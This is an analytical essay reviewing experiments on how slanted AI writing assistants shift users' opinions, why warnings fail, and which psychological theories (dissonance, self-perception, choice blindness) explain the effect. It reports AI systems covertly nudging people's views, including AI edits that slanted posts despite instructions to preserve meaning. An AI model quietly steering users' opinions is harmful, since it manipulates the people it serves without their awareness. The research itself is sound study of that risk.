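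The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. On average, people with the assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's side, while the control group didn't shift.

The earlier measurement lets researchers see how much each person changed and check whether a shift came from people who were undecided or from people who had held the opposite view. Recorded answers can't be misremembered, unlike the recalled opinions in the 2023 study. People should also feel less committed to an answer they gave weeks ago than to one they have just given.

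Surveying people before the writing task also makes the estimates more precise, because most of the variation in their opinions afterward was already there before the task. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones removes 64% of the variance (0.8² = 0.64). An experiment with 1,000 people is then about as precise as one with 2,800 people and no earlier survey.

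The control group's average opinion didn't move, which suggests that writing an essay doesn't by itself push opinion in one direction. Writing may still have had an effect, since supporters and opponents could each have become surer of their own side without changing the average.

The 2023 study used assistants with opposite slants on the same topic, but neither experiment in the follow-up is reported to have done so, which leaves open whether merely having an assistant changes people's answers. Such an effect is hard to believe, because it would have to make people more liberal about the death penalty and more conservative about fracking.

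### People who accepted nothing

In the testing experiment, about 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its text. Dolan reports that the shift occurred even among them, as does Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. If so, writers can't protect their opinions just by rejecting every suggestion.

The evidence for this may be weaker than it sounds. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". She may have meant that the researchers analysed these participants separately and found a shift. But her words would also be true if the researchers had only included them in the overall average, which can shift even if they don't. If the 70% who accepted a suggestion shifted by 0.64 points and everyone else didn't shift at all, the average shift would be 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.45 points.

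Even a separate analysis would have a problem, because assistants were assigned at random but participants chose whether to accept suggestions. Suppose three in ten people already support testing and ignore the assistant because they have plenty of their own arguments. Without an assistant, they would average 3.6 on the survey and everyone else would average 2.9. A control group with the same mix of people would average 0.3 × 3.6 + 0.7 × 2.9 = 3.11. The people who accepted nothing would therefore be about half a point more favorable than the control group, even if the suggestions had no effect on them.

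The bias probably went the other way. In the 2023 experiment, people took less text from an assistant that contradicted their earlier opinion. If the same was true here, opponents of testing were more likely to accept nothing, and comparing everyone who accepted nothing with the whole control group would make the assistant's influence look smaller than it was. In the four-topic experiment, researchers can instead compare each person who accepted nothing with their own earlier answer. That is better, but still not as good as random assignment, since people who ignore an assistant may also differ in how easily they change their minds.

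People who accept no suggestions can still take ideas from them and put those ideas in their own words. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, argues that people can reject everything a machine offers and still end up thinking about different questions than they started with. Independent readers could test this by rating the essays of people who accepted no suggestions. If those essays also leaned toward the assistant's side, the writers had picked up its ideas without accepting its text.

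A cleaner experiment would randomly assign some people to see suggestions they can't accept. The closest existing evidence comes from quiz questions. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they had asked for its advice or the software displayed it unasked. People with access to the AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

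So people don't have to ask for advice to be influenced by it. But someone who sees an answer on the screen can still choose to give that answer, so these experiments don't isolate people who saw the advice and rejected it. People also have little to weigh the advice against when a factual question is one that most can't answer, whereas most people have at least some opinion about the death penalty.

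### What the list can and can't explain

Williams-Ceci and colleagues included the list to test whether suggestions work only by putting one side's arguments in people's minds. Since the list had a smaller effect than the assistant did, they conclude that exposure to the arguments doesn't fully explain the assistant's influence. Dolan goes further and writes that the result suggests "the act of typing alongside the program shapes our thoughts".

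The study randomly assigned participants to the list or the assistant, so there is good evidence that this assistant changed opinions more than this list did. A company that wanted to influence people could therefore have more effect with autocomplete than with a page of arguments. The reason is much less clear, because the assistant differed from the list in at least three ways.

One difference is that people read the list before they started writing and may have forgotten much of it as they wrote. The assistant made suggestions while they were deciding what to say next, when an idea is most useful.

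The assistant's suggestions were also repetitive. Someone who sees fifteen suggestions of 24 words each sees 360 words in favor of testing, and much of that text probably makes the same few points. Repetition can make a claim more convincing even when the reader writes nothing.

Another difference, and the one Dolan emphasizes, is interactivity. The assistant responded to what people had written and let them add its words to their own essays, while the list did neither.

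Researchers could separate these explanations by pairing participants. Suppose Carla writes with the assistant. Dana then writes her own essay and sees the same suggestions at the same points in the task, but in a box beside her text, where she can't accept them. If, across many such pairs, opinions tend to shift more among participants who can accept suggestions than among those who can't, interactivity must matter. If both groups shift equally, repeatedly showing people a list of arguments might change their opinions as much as autocomplete does.

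Until someone runs an experiment like this, the list result is mainly evidence against the simplest explanation, that reading the arguments once is enough. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify a specific psychological mechanism.

### Warnings before and after writing

In the four-topic experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift.

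This result surprised the researchers, who had predicted that warnings would work because they often help against misinformation. The result is also stronger evidence than the similar finding on chatbot bias by Fisher and colleagues, because here the researchers decided who got a warning.

Most participants didn't notice the bias. According to Science News, about three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most denied that it had influenced them. Telling people afterwards that the suggestions were biased may have failed partly because someone who is sure the suggestions didn't affect her has no reason to change her answer.

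Alternatively, people may have believed the warning and still found the arguments convincing. A resident who learns that a leaflet came from the shopkeepers' association can reasonably still agree with it about deliveries. Changing one's opinion despite a warning is therefore not always a failure of judgment. But the list also contained arguments for testing and changed people's opinions less, so the quality of the arguments probably doesn't fully explain the shift.

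The result also bears on demand effects, in which participants change their answers to please the researchers. Participants with that motive would presumably try to resist an assistant that the researchers had told them was biased. If demand effects had caused most of the original shift, the warnings should have made it smaller.

According to the paper's abstract and Naaman, the warning was about bias, but Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. The difference matters because a person who expects mistakes will look for false statements, and a one-sided argument may contain only true ones, such as that the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

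"Nothing helped" is also a little too strong, because the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings. Suppose the researchers split the 1,097 people evenly into four groups, the shift was again about 0.45 points, and the correlation between earlier and later answers was 0.8. They would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.17 points, or more than a third of the shift, but less than a one in three chance of detecting a reduction of a fifth. The experiment still gives good evidence that the warnings didn't remove most of the influence.

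Requarth compares the result with a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass, in which a computer praised people who were playing a guessing game. The researchers repeatedly told some of these players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played. These players still rated their own performance higher than players who got neutral feedback did. Flattery differs greatly from political argument, but in both cases people knew something was wrong with what the computer told them and were influenced anyway.

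### Stepping in while people write

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may need "interventions in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions". No published experiment seems to have tested how such interventions affect attitudes, but researchers have tried to change which suggestions people accept.

The best evidence comes from a university data science course, where Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (*Think Before You Accept*, 2026) had students write a short research proposal and then gave each of them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to briefly explain each decision in writing.

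Students who gave no reasons accepted 81% of the sound suggestions and 65% of the flawed ones, a gap of 16 points. Those who had to give reasons accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones, a gap of 45 points. All of the students had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, but the first group still accepted most of the flawed suggestions, so people can't rely much on such a note.

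Many of the written reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments like "stronger evidence" and "it's reasonable", so the pause may have helped as much as thinking of a reason. Requiring a reason would also be very annoying in autocomplete, where a writer can see dozens of suggestions in a few minutes.

A gentler approach is to show people information about the AI before they write. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as religion and trust, and charted its answers. Then 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts with autocomplete. AI supplied 36% of the text for people who saw no chart and 24% for those who saw it at the start.

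This result is less certain than it looks, because two other versions of the chart had no clear effect. One of them compared the AI's values with the participant's own, and the researchers had expected it to work best. The statistical test also treats each person's two texts as independent. If people's reliance on AI in one text correlated with their reliance on it in the other above about 0.4, the result would not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

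*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes software that shows writers, as they type, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion. In a think-aloud study, participants used the display to decide when to rephrase. A similar display could show which side of a question the recent suggestions have favored, which would be closer to what Williams-Ceci has in mind.

None of these studies measured whether people's opinions changed. Their interventions led people to accept fewer bad suggestions, use less AI text, or track how much they borrowed. If people's opinions shift mainly because they adopt the assistant's sentences, these changes should reduce the shift. If seeing the suggestions is enough to shift opinions, someone could reject every biased sentence, give a good reason each time, and still change her mind.

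Naaman takes a simpler approach and writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI. He then doesn't have to spot bias in a suggestion, because he has already decided what he wants to say. This habit should be easy to test by randomly assigning some people to write a few notes before the assistant switches on.

### Replications, null results and duration

By early December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a replication of these experiments. The evidence that autocomplete changes attitudes comes from the 2023 study, a repeat on a second topic by the same team, and the two experiments from 2026. It covers a good range of topics, and the team reported that its prediction about warnings was wrong. But overlapping groups of researchers ran all of these experiments, using assistants they had slanted themselves. Another team might make different choices about the software, the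 questions or the analysis.

There also seem to be no published null results for slanted autocomplete. This is only weakly reassuring when so few people have looked.

The nearest null result comes from chatbot conversations. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's attitudes when researchers told the models to argue for a side, but not when the models discussed the topic naturally. The second result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. This fits the idea that most of the effect comes from deliberate slant, although Shu and colleagues found a small effect from historical summaries that nobody had told the model to slant.

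Nobody seems to have measured how long the shift from autocomplete lasts. The most relevant figures again come from conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a follow-up in which 2,782 people gave their opinions again 5 to 10 months after talking to an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had faded to 14% of its original size, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. If the half-point shift on standardized testing faded by the same proportion, it would shrink to about 0.07 points.

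Naaman told Science News that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". But those people would have to hold their new opinion until election day, and it would have to change their vote. Daily suggestions might renew a small effect as it fades, but the 2026 experiments didn't test this either.

A follow-up survey would be fairly easy to add to an experiment like the one on four topics, since the researchers contacted the same people twice, weeks apart. Debriefing probably wouldn't distort the results much, because explaining the bias didn't reduce the shift. For the same reason, telling participants how a study tried to influence them, which is standard ethical practice, may not restore their original opinions.

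## Why writers move toward the suggestions: replayed sessions and older psychology experiments

There is fairly good evidence that opinionated assistants shift people's opinions, but much less evidence about why. Researchers have looked for reasons by asking writers what they were thinking and by searching logs for signs of influence. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people come to believe things they have said or written, and several of their explanations could apply to AI suggestions.

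### Three steps, and one writer who took them

For *Reactive Writers*, researchers had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant that suggested text either praising or criticizing social media. Right afterwards, each writer spent 30 to 45 minutes on a video call with an interviewer, who replayed the session and paused it to ask questions such as "What were you planning to write here?"

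The researchers call the pattern they found reactive writing because the writers mainly judged and extended suggested ideas instead of producing their own first. Reactive writing has three steps, and one participant, P7, went through all of them.

The shift toward the suggestions starts with attention capture. One writer, P7, had planned to write that social media helps people with unusual interests find each other. When P7 paused, the assistant offered text "along the lines of what I was thinking", and P7 began reading it. Other writers found these interruptions irritating, and one, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible to keep the assistant from suggesting anything.

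Next, the writer decides whether to include the suggestion by asking whether she agrees with it, which is an easier question than what she thinks about the topic. Participant P7 accepted two rather general sentences because they didn't contradict the planned argument, though P7 wouldn't have written them.

Finally, writers personalize the suggestions they accept. P7 deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they doubted that the benefits outweighed the harms, although the remaining sentence was, if anything, a stronger claim. P7 then supported the assistant's sentence by adding personal experience to explain how social media connects people.

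When the interviewer asked about influence, P7 denied any, citing the suggestions they had rejected. P7 may well be right, since they had meant to praise social media from the start. P15 is a clearer case of influence. P15 planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but had the assistant that was critical of it and accepted its text about fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". A writer can agree with every sentence and still end up with an essay that gives a different impression from the one they intended.

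Even writers who rejected suggestions sometimes let them set the topic. P5 disagreed with the favorable assistant and wrote rebuttals of its points.

P1 and P2 are among the few people on record as accepting opinionated text without reading all of it. They read the first few suggestions completely, came to trust the assistant, and then began "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". Two people out of 19 isn't a useful estimate of how common this is, partly because others may have done the same without mentioning it. But P1 and P2's accounts suggest that attention checks early in a session could miss people who stop reading suggestions fully later on.

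### The same pattern in the logs

The researchers then analysed 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 social media experiment, 829 with an assistant and 462 without. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds rather than 269. If accepting text had taken no time and they had written the rest at the usual speed, they would have needed about 186 seconds.

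Writers probably spent much of the extra time judging suggestions. In an average session, suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds, always while the writer had stopped typing. The control group also paused, and the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during its pauses. That leaves roughly 40 seconds of extra pausing per essay.

The true time saving may be somewhat larger. The researchers removed faulty logs and unusually short or long sessions, which excluded 17% of the people with an assistant but only 9% of the control group. Some of the excluded people with an assistant may have finished very quickly because they let it write almost everything.

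To see whether the suggestions influenced people's ideas, the researchers used language models to help sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction", for example, accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. People with the critical assistant wrote more about such harms than the control group did, and people with the favorable one wrote more about benefits such as global connections. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so this is good evidence that the assistants changed what people wrote about.

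Some of that change is text that people accepted, so the researchers also looked at the words people typed themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it anywhere in the essay, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. If 20% of writers would bring up a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, these odds ratios correspond to about 50% and 29% among those who saw one.

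These two figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between assistants, because suggestions also depend on what the writer has already typed. Someone who types "My daughter can't put her phone down" will probably get a suggestion about addiction, but she would have written about addiction anyway. People who write longer essays also tend to cover more topics, and they see more suggestions because they tend to pause more often. Random assignment doesn't solve either problem, because it determined only which assistant people had, not which topics came up.

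An opposing bias lowers the odds ratio for self-written text, because a writer who accepts a sentence about addiction no longer needs to make the point herself. The logs record when each suggestion appeared, so researchers could get a better estimate by counting only topics that the writer hadn't mentioned when the suggestion appeared. Better still, they could compare how much people with each assistant wrote about a topic in their own words.

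### Proposals for different interfaces

*Reactive Writers* ends with several proposals for designers. An assistant could show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or the writer's position could appear less often, in a sidebar. The assistant could also offer alternatives and show how each would change the surrounding text.

The study didn't test any of these. The sidebar seems the most promising, because a writer could finish her own thought before looking at it. Smart Compose's confidence threshold came close to limiting inline suggestions to clear cases, since a model is most confident when the next words are easy to predict. Offering alternatives may help less, because they may all share the model's slant, and Buschek and colleagues found that people accepted a suggestion more often when the list was longer.

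### Four explanations for a changed mind

Suppose the resident who is commenting on the street closure accepts "which would hurt local shops" and is more opposed to the plan a week later. Psychologists could explain this in at least four ways:

| Explanation | Why she is more opposed | Who should shift most | Can people shift if they accept nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information | She hadn't thought about the shops, and it is a good point | People who know little about the topic | Yes, if they read the suggestions |
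| Cognitive dissonance | She had supported the plan, and having criticized it makes her uncomfortable until she changes her mind | People who wrote something they disagreed with and had no strong outside reason to | Only if they wrote something against their own view |
| Self-perception | She had no clear view, and infers one from her comment | People whose views are weak or vague | Only if their own sentences moved toward the assistant's side |
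| Biased scanning | Once she is thinking about the shops, more reasons against the plan come to mind, and few reasons for it | People who develop the suggested side in their own thoughts | Yes |

More than one of these explanations could be true. She might learn something new about deliveries, think of two more objections, and then conclude from her own comment that she is against the plan.

### Arguing for a side, or only expecting to

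In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King published an experiment in which people gave speeches for positions that weren't their own. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) summarize it in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. One topic, they write, was how many movie theaters would still be open in three years. The speakers' opinions moved toward what they had argued, and further than those of people who didn't take part actively. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) report that improvising a speech changed opinions more than reading out a prepared one.

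Janis and King thought that the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments, which is close to biased scanning. A writer who accepts one suggested sentence after another resembles someone reading out a prepared speech, while a writer who accepts a sentence and then adds her own reasons, as P7 did, is closer to improvising. So the writers whose opinions shift most may not be the ones who accept the most text.

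Greenwald (1969) found that people's opinions can change before they have argued for a position. In the main experiment of *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, 50 students first said whether college education should be general or specialized. Each was then assigned a side to defend in an essay, regardless of their own view. They judged whether ten statements about the issue were valid, then gave their opinion again on a scale from 0 to 20. The experiment ended before anyone wrote the essay.

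Students who expected to defend specialized education ended up about 2 points more favorable to it than students who started with the same view but expected to defend general education, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.6. The way students judged the ten statements may explain this. Those who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, while those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about the same number from each side.

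Self-perception and dissonance don't easily explain this result, because the students hadn't yet said anything they could infer an opinion from or feel uncomfortable about, although going along with the assignment may count as a small commitment. The result also makes it more believable that slanted suggestions affect people who never accept one. But Greenwald's students had to prepare for an assignment, while a writer can ignore a suggestion. The experiment was also small, and some students may have guessed what Greenwald was looking for.

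### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith tested a different idea, that people change their minds to escape the discomfort of having said something they don't believe. They had 71 male Stanford students spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, and another half hour giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 and others $20 (more than $200 in today's money) to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun.

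Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment asked the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to 5 (extremely enjoyable). Students who hadn't told anyone that the tasks were fun gave an average rating of −0.45. The average was −0.05 for those paid $20 and 1.35 for those paid $1.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts this order. In it, the discomfort depends on

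D / (D + C),

where D stands for everything that conflicts with what the person said, and C for everything that justifies saying it. Suppose the memory of a boring hour has a weight of 4. If one dollar is a justification with a weight of 1, the result is 4/5, or 0.8. If twenty dollars has a weight of 12, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. A student with a poor excuse for lying is therefore under more pressure to decide that the tasks weren't so bad.

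Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the students who got $1 had argued harder. Raters who didn't know about the payments scored recordings of the conversations. The students who got $20 scored slightly higher on all five measures, including how convincing they were. So biased scanning can't easily explain the result of this experiment.

The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests, though. Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 people, seven of them from the $1 group. Two of those seven had told the next participant that the experiment was really boring. They would presumably have given the tasks low ratings, so including them would probably have narrowed the gap between the groups.

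Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that the results of this experiment could be explained without assuming that anyone felt uncomfortable. An observer who hears a student praise a task will assume he means it if he was paid one dollar, but will suspect he is doing it for the money if he was paid twenty. In Bem's theory of self-perception, people whose own feelings are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" have to judge themselves much as an outside observer would.

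Psychologists spent years trying to find out whether dissonance or self-perception explained the change in opinion. Two teams reminded people of their original opinion when they had to argue against it. If dissonance caused the change, the reminder should have increased it by making the conflict more obvious. If self-perception did, the reminder should have reduced it, because people who know what they think don't have to infer it. One team found less change and the other found more.

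In *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*, Greenwald (1975) showed that supporters of either theory could have predicted either result. A reminder of the old opinion might make it harder to give up, which would reduce the change even if dissonance is at work. It might also make the new statement look more sincere. If a priest known for opposing abortion marches in favor of it, people will assume he has really changed his mind. Greenwald concluded that attitude surveys alone can't settle which theory is right, though physiological measurements might.

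*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) proposes, as a compromise, that dissonance explains what happens when people act against their views and self-perception explains what happens when they act in line with them. Most accepted suggestions would then fall under self-perception, because the writers in the replayed sessions mostly accepted text that they agreed with or at least didn't dispute.

The writers' sense of control also matters for both theories. Nobody paid them to accept a particular sentence, and they felt free to refuse, so their situation is more like the $1 condition than the $20 one. P2 noticed drifting from a neutral position but was "fine with it" because the text could always be taken back. But writers also have an excuse that Festinger's students lacked, since they can tell themselves that the software wrote the sentence.

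A much larger experiment has since cast doubt on how much having a choice matters. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024), 39 laboratories in 19 countries tested 4,898 people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, some students wrote in favor of a tuition increase and others wrote a neutral essay. Those who argued for the increase became more favorable to it than the others did. But students who were given a choice about writing in favor shifted no more than students who were told to, although dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when people have a choice.

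Writing in favor of a position moved opinions whether or not people felt free, which is the useful part of this result for understanding AI suggestions. It fits the explanation that the reasons people think of while writing change their opinions. New information or demand effects could also explain the result, since people who wrote the neutral essay got no arguments about tuition and no hint of what the researchers might want to hear.

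### Defending an answer one never gave

In choice blindness experiments, people choose an option, and researchers then secretly give them a different one as if they had chosen it. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photo, and often explained why they had preferred it.

Strandberg and colleagues tried this with political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as that the state should take over the running of schools. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale, so a person who had agreed with a policy now seemed to have disagreed with it. Half the participants only had to state the position shown on the screen, and the other half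 also had to explain it. Everyone could change an answer that looked wrong.

People accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. In a second experiment with 232 people, they accepted 50%. They were more likely to accept an altered answer if they had been unsure of their original one. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning caught more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

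Everyone rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The combined results imply that people who had accepted an altered answer without explaining it moved about 20 points toward it on a 100-point scale, and were still 10 points closer a week later. People who had explained it moved about 30 points, and were still about 20 points closer a week later. Unaltered answers barely changed.

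Strandberg and colleagues conclude that giving reasons makes the change considerably larger. The support for this is mixed, because having to explain an answer also helped people notice that it had been altered. People who explained accepted about 45% of the altered answers, compared with 55% for the others, so comparing only the accepted answers means comparing somewhat different people. Across all altered answers, accepted or not, explaining added only about 3 points to the change measured minutes later, a difference that could easily be due to chance in either experiment.

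This kind of selection probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Suppose the people who caught an alteration only because they had to explain it would otherwise have accepted it and not shifted at all. Leaving them out would then raise the average shift from 20 points to about 24, still well short of 30.

Participants in these experiments received no arguments, so new information can't explain the shift. Demand effects are also less likely than in the older experiments, because people thought they were defending their own view. Strandberg and colleagues prefer self-perception as the explanation. They stress that the participants weren't being irrational. If someone half remembers her real answer and has just seen a record of a different one, a position in between is a sensible guess.

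The results are less clear about biased scanning. If thinking of reasons shifts opinions, people who spent longer defending an accepted answer should have shifted more, but they didn't. However, speaking time is a crude measure of how many reasons someone thinks of. Among people who eventually corrected an answer, those who took longer did shift slightly more toward the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that some of them had begun to argue for it before they noticed the error. A writer who considers a suggestion for a while before rejecting it might be affected similarly.

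A writer who presses tab to accept a suggestion knows that the words came from software, whereas Strandberg's participants did not know that anyone had changed their answers. Their situation is therefore most like the writer's later on, when she may remember her comment but not which phrases she accepted.

Choice blindness is also a reason for caution about the interviews. If people can fluently explain political positions they never took, writers may also have made up some of their reasons for accepting suggestions after the fact. The replay helped them remember what they did, but it can't show whether they were right about why they did it.

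### Arguing back less

People may also resist an AI less than they resist another person. Tomaino (2026) describes experiments on this in *From People to Prompts*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

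People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the AI changed their minds more. Tomaino and Jung had found in pilot studies that people consider AI harder to persuade. Many thought it had no real opinions, or that its position was fixed in advance. People have less reason to argue with something they don't expect to persuade.

Since the same kind of model wrote every reply, the difference presumably comes from what people believed about their partner. It is harder to show that arguing less made them easier to persuade, because someone who finds a message convincing also has less reason to argue with it. The belief isn't necessary for persuasion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognize the AI as AI.

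Autocomplete gives writers even less reason to argue, because a suggestion needs no reply and disappears when they keep typing. A writer who thinks "that's not true" and moves on has rejected the suggestion without having to think of a reason against it. Some writers in the replayed sessions did argue back in their essays, but they disagreed strongly with their assistant. Reduced arguing probably matters mainly because it makes the other explanations more likely to apply, since one-sided reasons have more effect on a person who isn't thinking of replies.

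### Which explanations fit best

New information almost certainly plays some part. P16 said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" wouldn't have come to mind without the suggestions. But in the 2026 experiment on standardized testing, a list of arguments changed opinions less than the assistant did, and participants in the choice blindness experiments changed their views without hearing any arguments.

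Of the possible explanations, cognitive dissonance fits the evidence worst. Writers mostly accepted sentences they found tolerable and reported very little discomfort, and the large replication didn't find the effect of free choice that the theory predicts. Dissonance may still explain some cases where people accepted text that contradicted their earlier opinion.

Biased scanning and self-perception are both more plausible. Self-perception fits the 2023 finding that people remembered their earlier opinions as closer to their assistant's, and it would explain a larger effect on topics where many people have no firm view. Biased scanning fits the way writers extended suggested topics in their own words. It is slightly more plausible than self-perception because it can also explain a shift among people who accepted no suggestions, if that shift is real, without assuming that their own sentences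 had already changed. But much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people were told to argue for a side.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to pull apart two things that a writing assistant combines, which are thinking of reasons for one side and presenting that side as one's own opinion. They could survey people about standardized testing, wait a few weeks, and randomly assign them to five groups:

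- One group writes about its own view with an assistant that favors testing.
- One has the same assistant, but writes what a typical supporter of testing would say.
- One is asked to sign a single sentence in favor of testing, with no reasons.
- One reads the suggestions that other people received and writes nothing.
- One does an unrelated task.

If biased scanning is the main cause, people who write as a typical supporter should shift about as much as people who write as themselves. If self-perception is the main cause, people writing as a typical supporter should shift much less, while signing one sentence should have a clear effect. If new information is enough, reading should shift opinions as much as writing does. The researchers would have to count everyone they asked to sign, including those who refused, to avoid again comparing groups that already differed in opinion.

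Dissonance would be the hardest to isolate, for the reasons Greenwald gave in 1975. The earlier survey would help, because dissonance should mostly affect signers who had opposed testing, and self-perception those who had been unsure. Measuring discomfort physically, such as by how much people sweat, would help more.

If answers to the earlier and later surveys correlate at 0.8, the experiment would need about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two groups. That is roughly 700 people in total, fewer than took part in either of the 2026 experiments.

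## Whole paragraphs drafted by AI: what writers approve and what readers see

Most of the writers described so far wrote their own text and took phrases or sentences from an assistant. People also ask chatbots for whole paragraphs and then only have to check them. Even if such a draft doesn't change the writer's beliefs, it can mislead readers about her opinion or what sort of person she is.

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured distortion in five studies with British adults. They define distortion as a systematic difference between the impression readers get of a writer from AI-assisted text and the one they get from her own. In three of the studies, 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. In two of those three, 11,091 other people judged the paragraphs without knowing which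 ones AI had written.

### The same opinion, written twice

The main study ran in summer 2025 with 1,501 writers. Each writer received three political propositions chosen at random from a list of 100. One proposition on the list was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition they received, writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two key reasons for their opinion, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

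A chatbot then wrote a paragraph on her behalf. The researchers used three models that were popular at the time (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o). Sometimes they gave the model only the number from 0 to 100, so it had to make up all the reasons. Other times they gave it the list of reasons, or the finished paragraph with an instruction to rewrite or improve it without changing its length.

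Writers had to edit the AI paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". They then chose which paragraph they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, or said they had no preference.

Finally, 10,017 readers each rated ten paragraphs. They answered 29 questions about the text and its writer, such as how confident the writer seemed and how much she probably earned. Nobody mentioned AI to them. Every writer had a paragraph of her own and an AI paragraph on the same proposition, so the comparison doesn't depend on which people like using AI.

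### Why so few edits

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small. The researchers had planned to analyse how much text writers changed, but writers changed so little that the researchers only analysed whether they had changed anything. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

In the experiment on letters to a legislator, by contrast, people edited about three quarters of the drafts. The difference may be partly because newer models write better. Two thirds of the drafts in this study were also based on reasons or a paragraph the writer had just supplied, so they should have needed less correction.

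The low number of edits doesn't mean that writers barely read the AI paragraphs, since they may have read them closely and agreed with them. Many said that the AI text expressed their view better than their own writing did. Writers had also just set out their opinion in three ways, so they were in a much better position to notice a wrong claim than someone who asks a chatbot what to say.

Laziness doesn't easily explain the 63% either. Writers save effort by leaving a draft alone, but not by choosing the AI paragraph over their own.

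Still, a writer who only skimmed the draft could have liked how polished it looked and said afterwards that it expressed her view well. The choice blindness experiments showed how easily people explain choices they never made. Researchers could add attention checks here too, by reversing one of the writer's reasons in some drafts.

Even a writer who checks the AI's draft carefully would probably miss most of the distortions Röttger and colleagues measured. She can check whether she agrees with each sentence, but she can't easily tell how confident or extreme the paragraph will seem to readers, because she knows what she thinks, including the doubts she didn't mention, and they have only the text. The distortions were also about the same whether or not the analysis included writers' edits.

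### What readers saw

Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative on a 100-point scale. They rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and their opinions about 4.5 points more extreme. They also tended to see AI-assisted writers as richer, better educated and more likely to be white.

In this study, "more extreme" means further from the middle of the scale, on either side. Supporters of a policy seemed more strongly in favor of it, and opponents more strongly against it. This differs from a political slant. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes such a slant in AI edits that pushed social media posts toward one side of a debate, even when the instructions were to preserve the posts' meaning.

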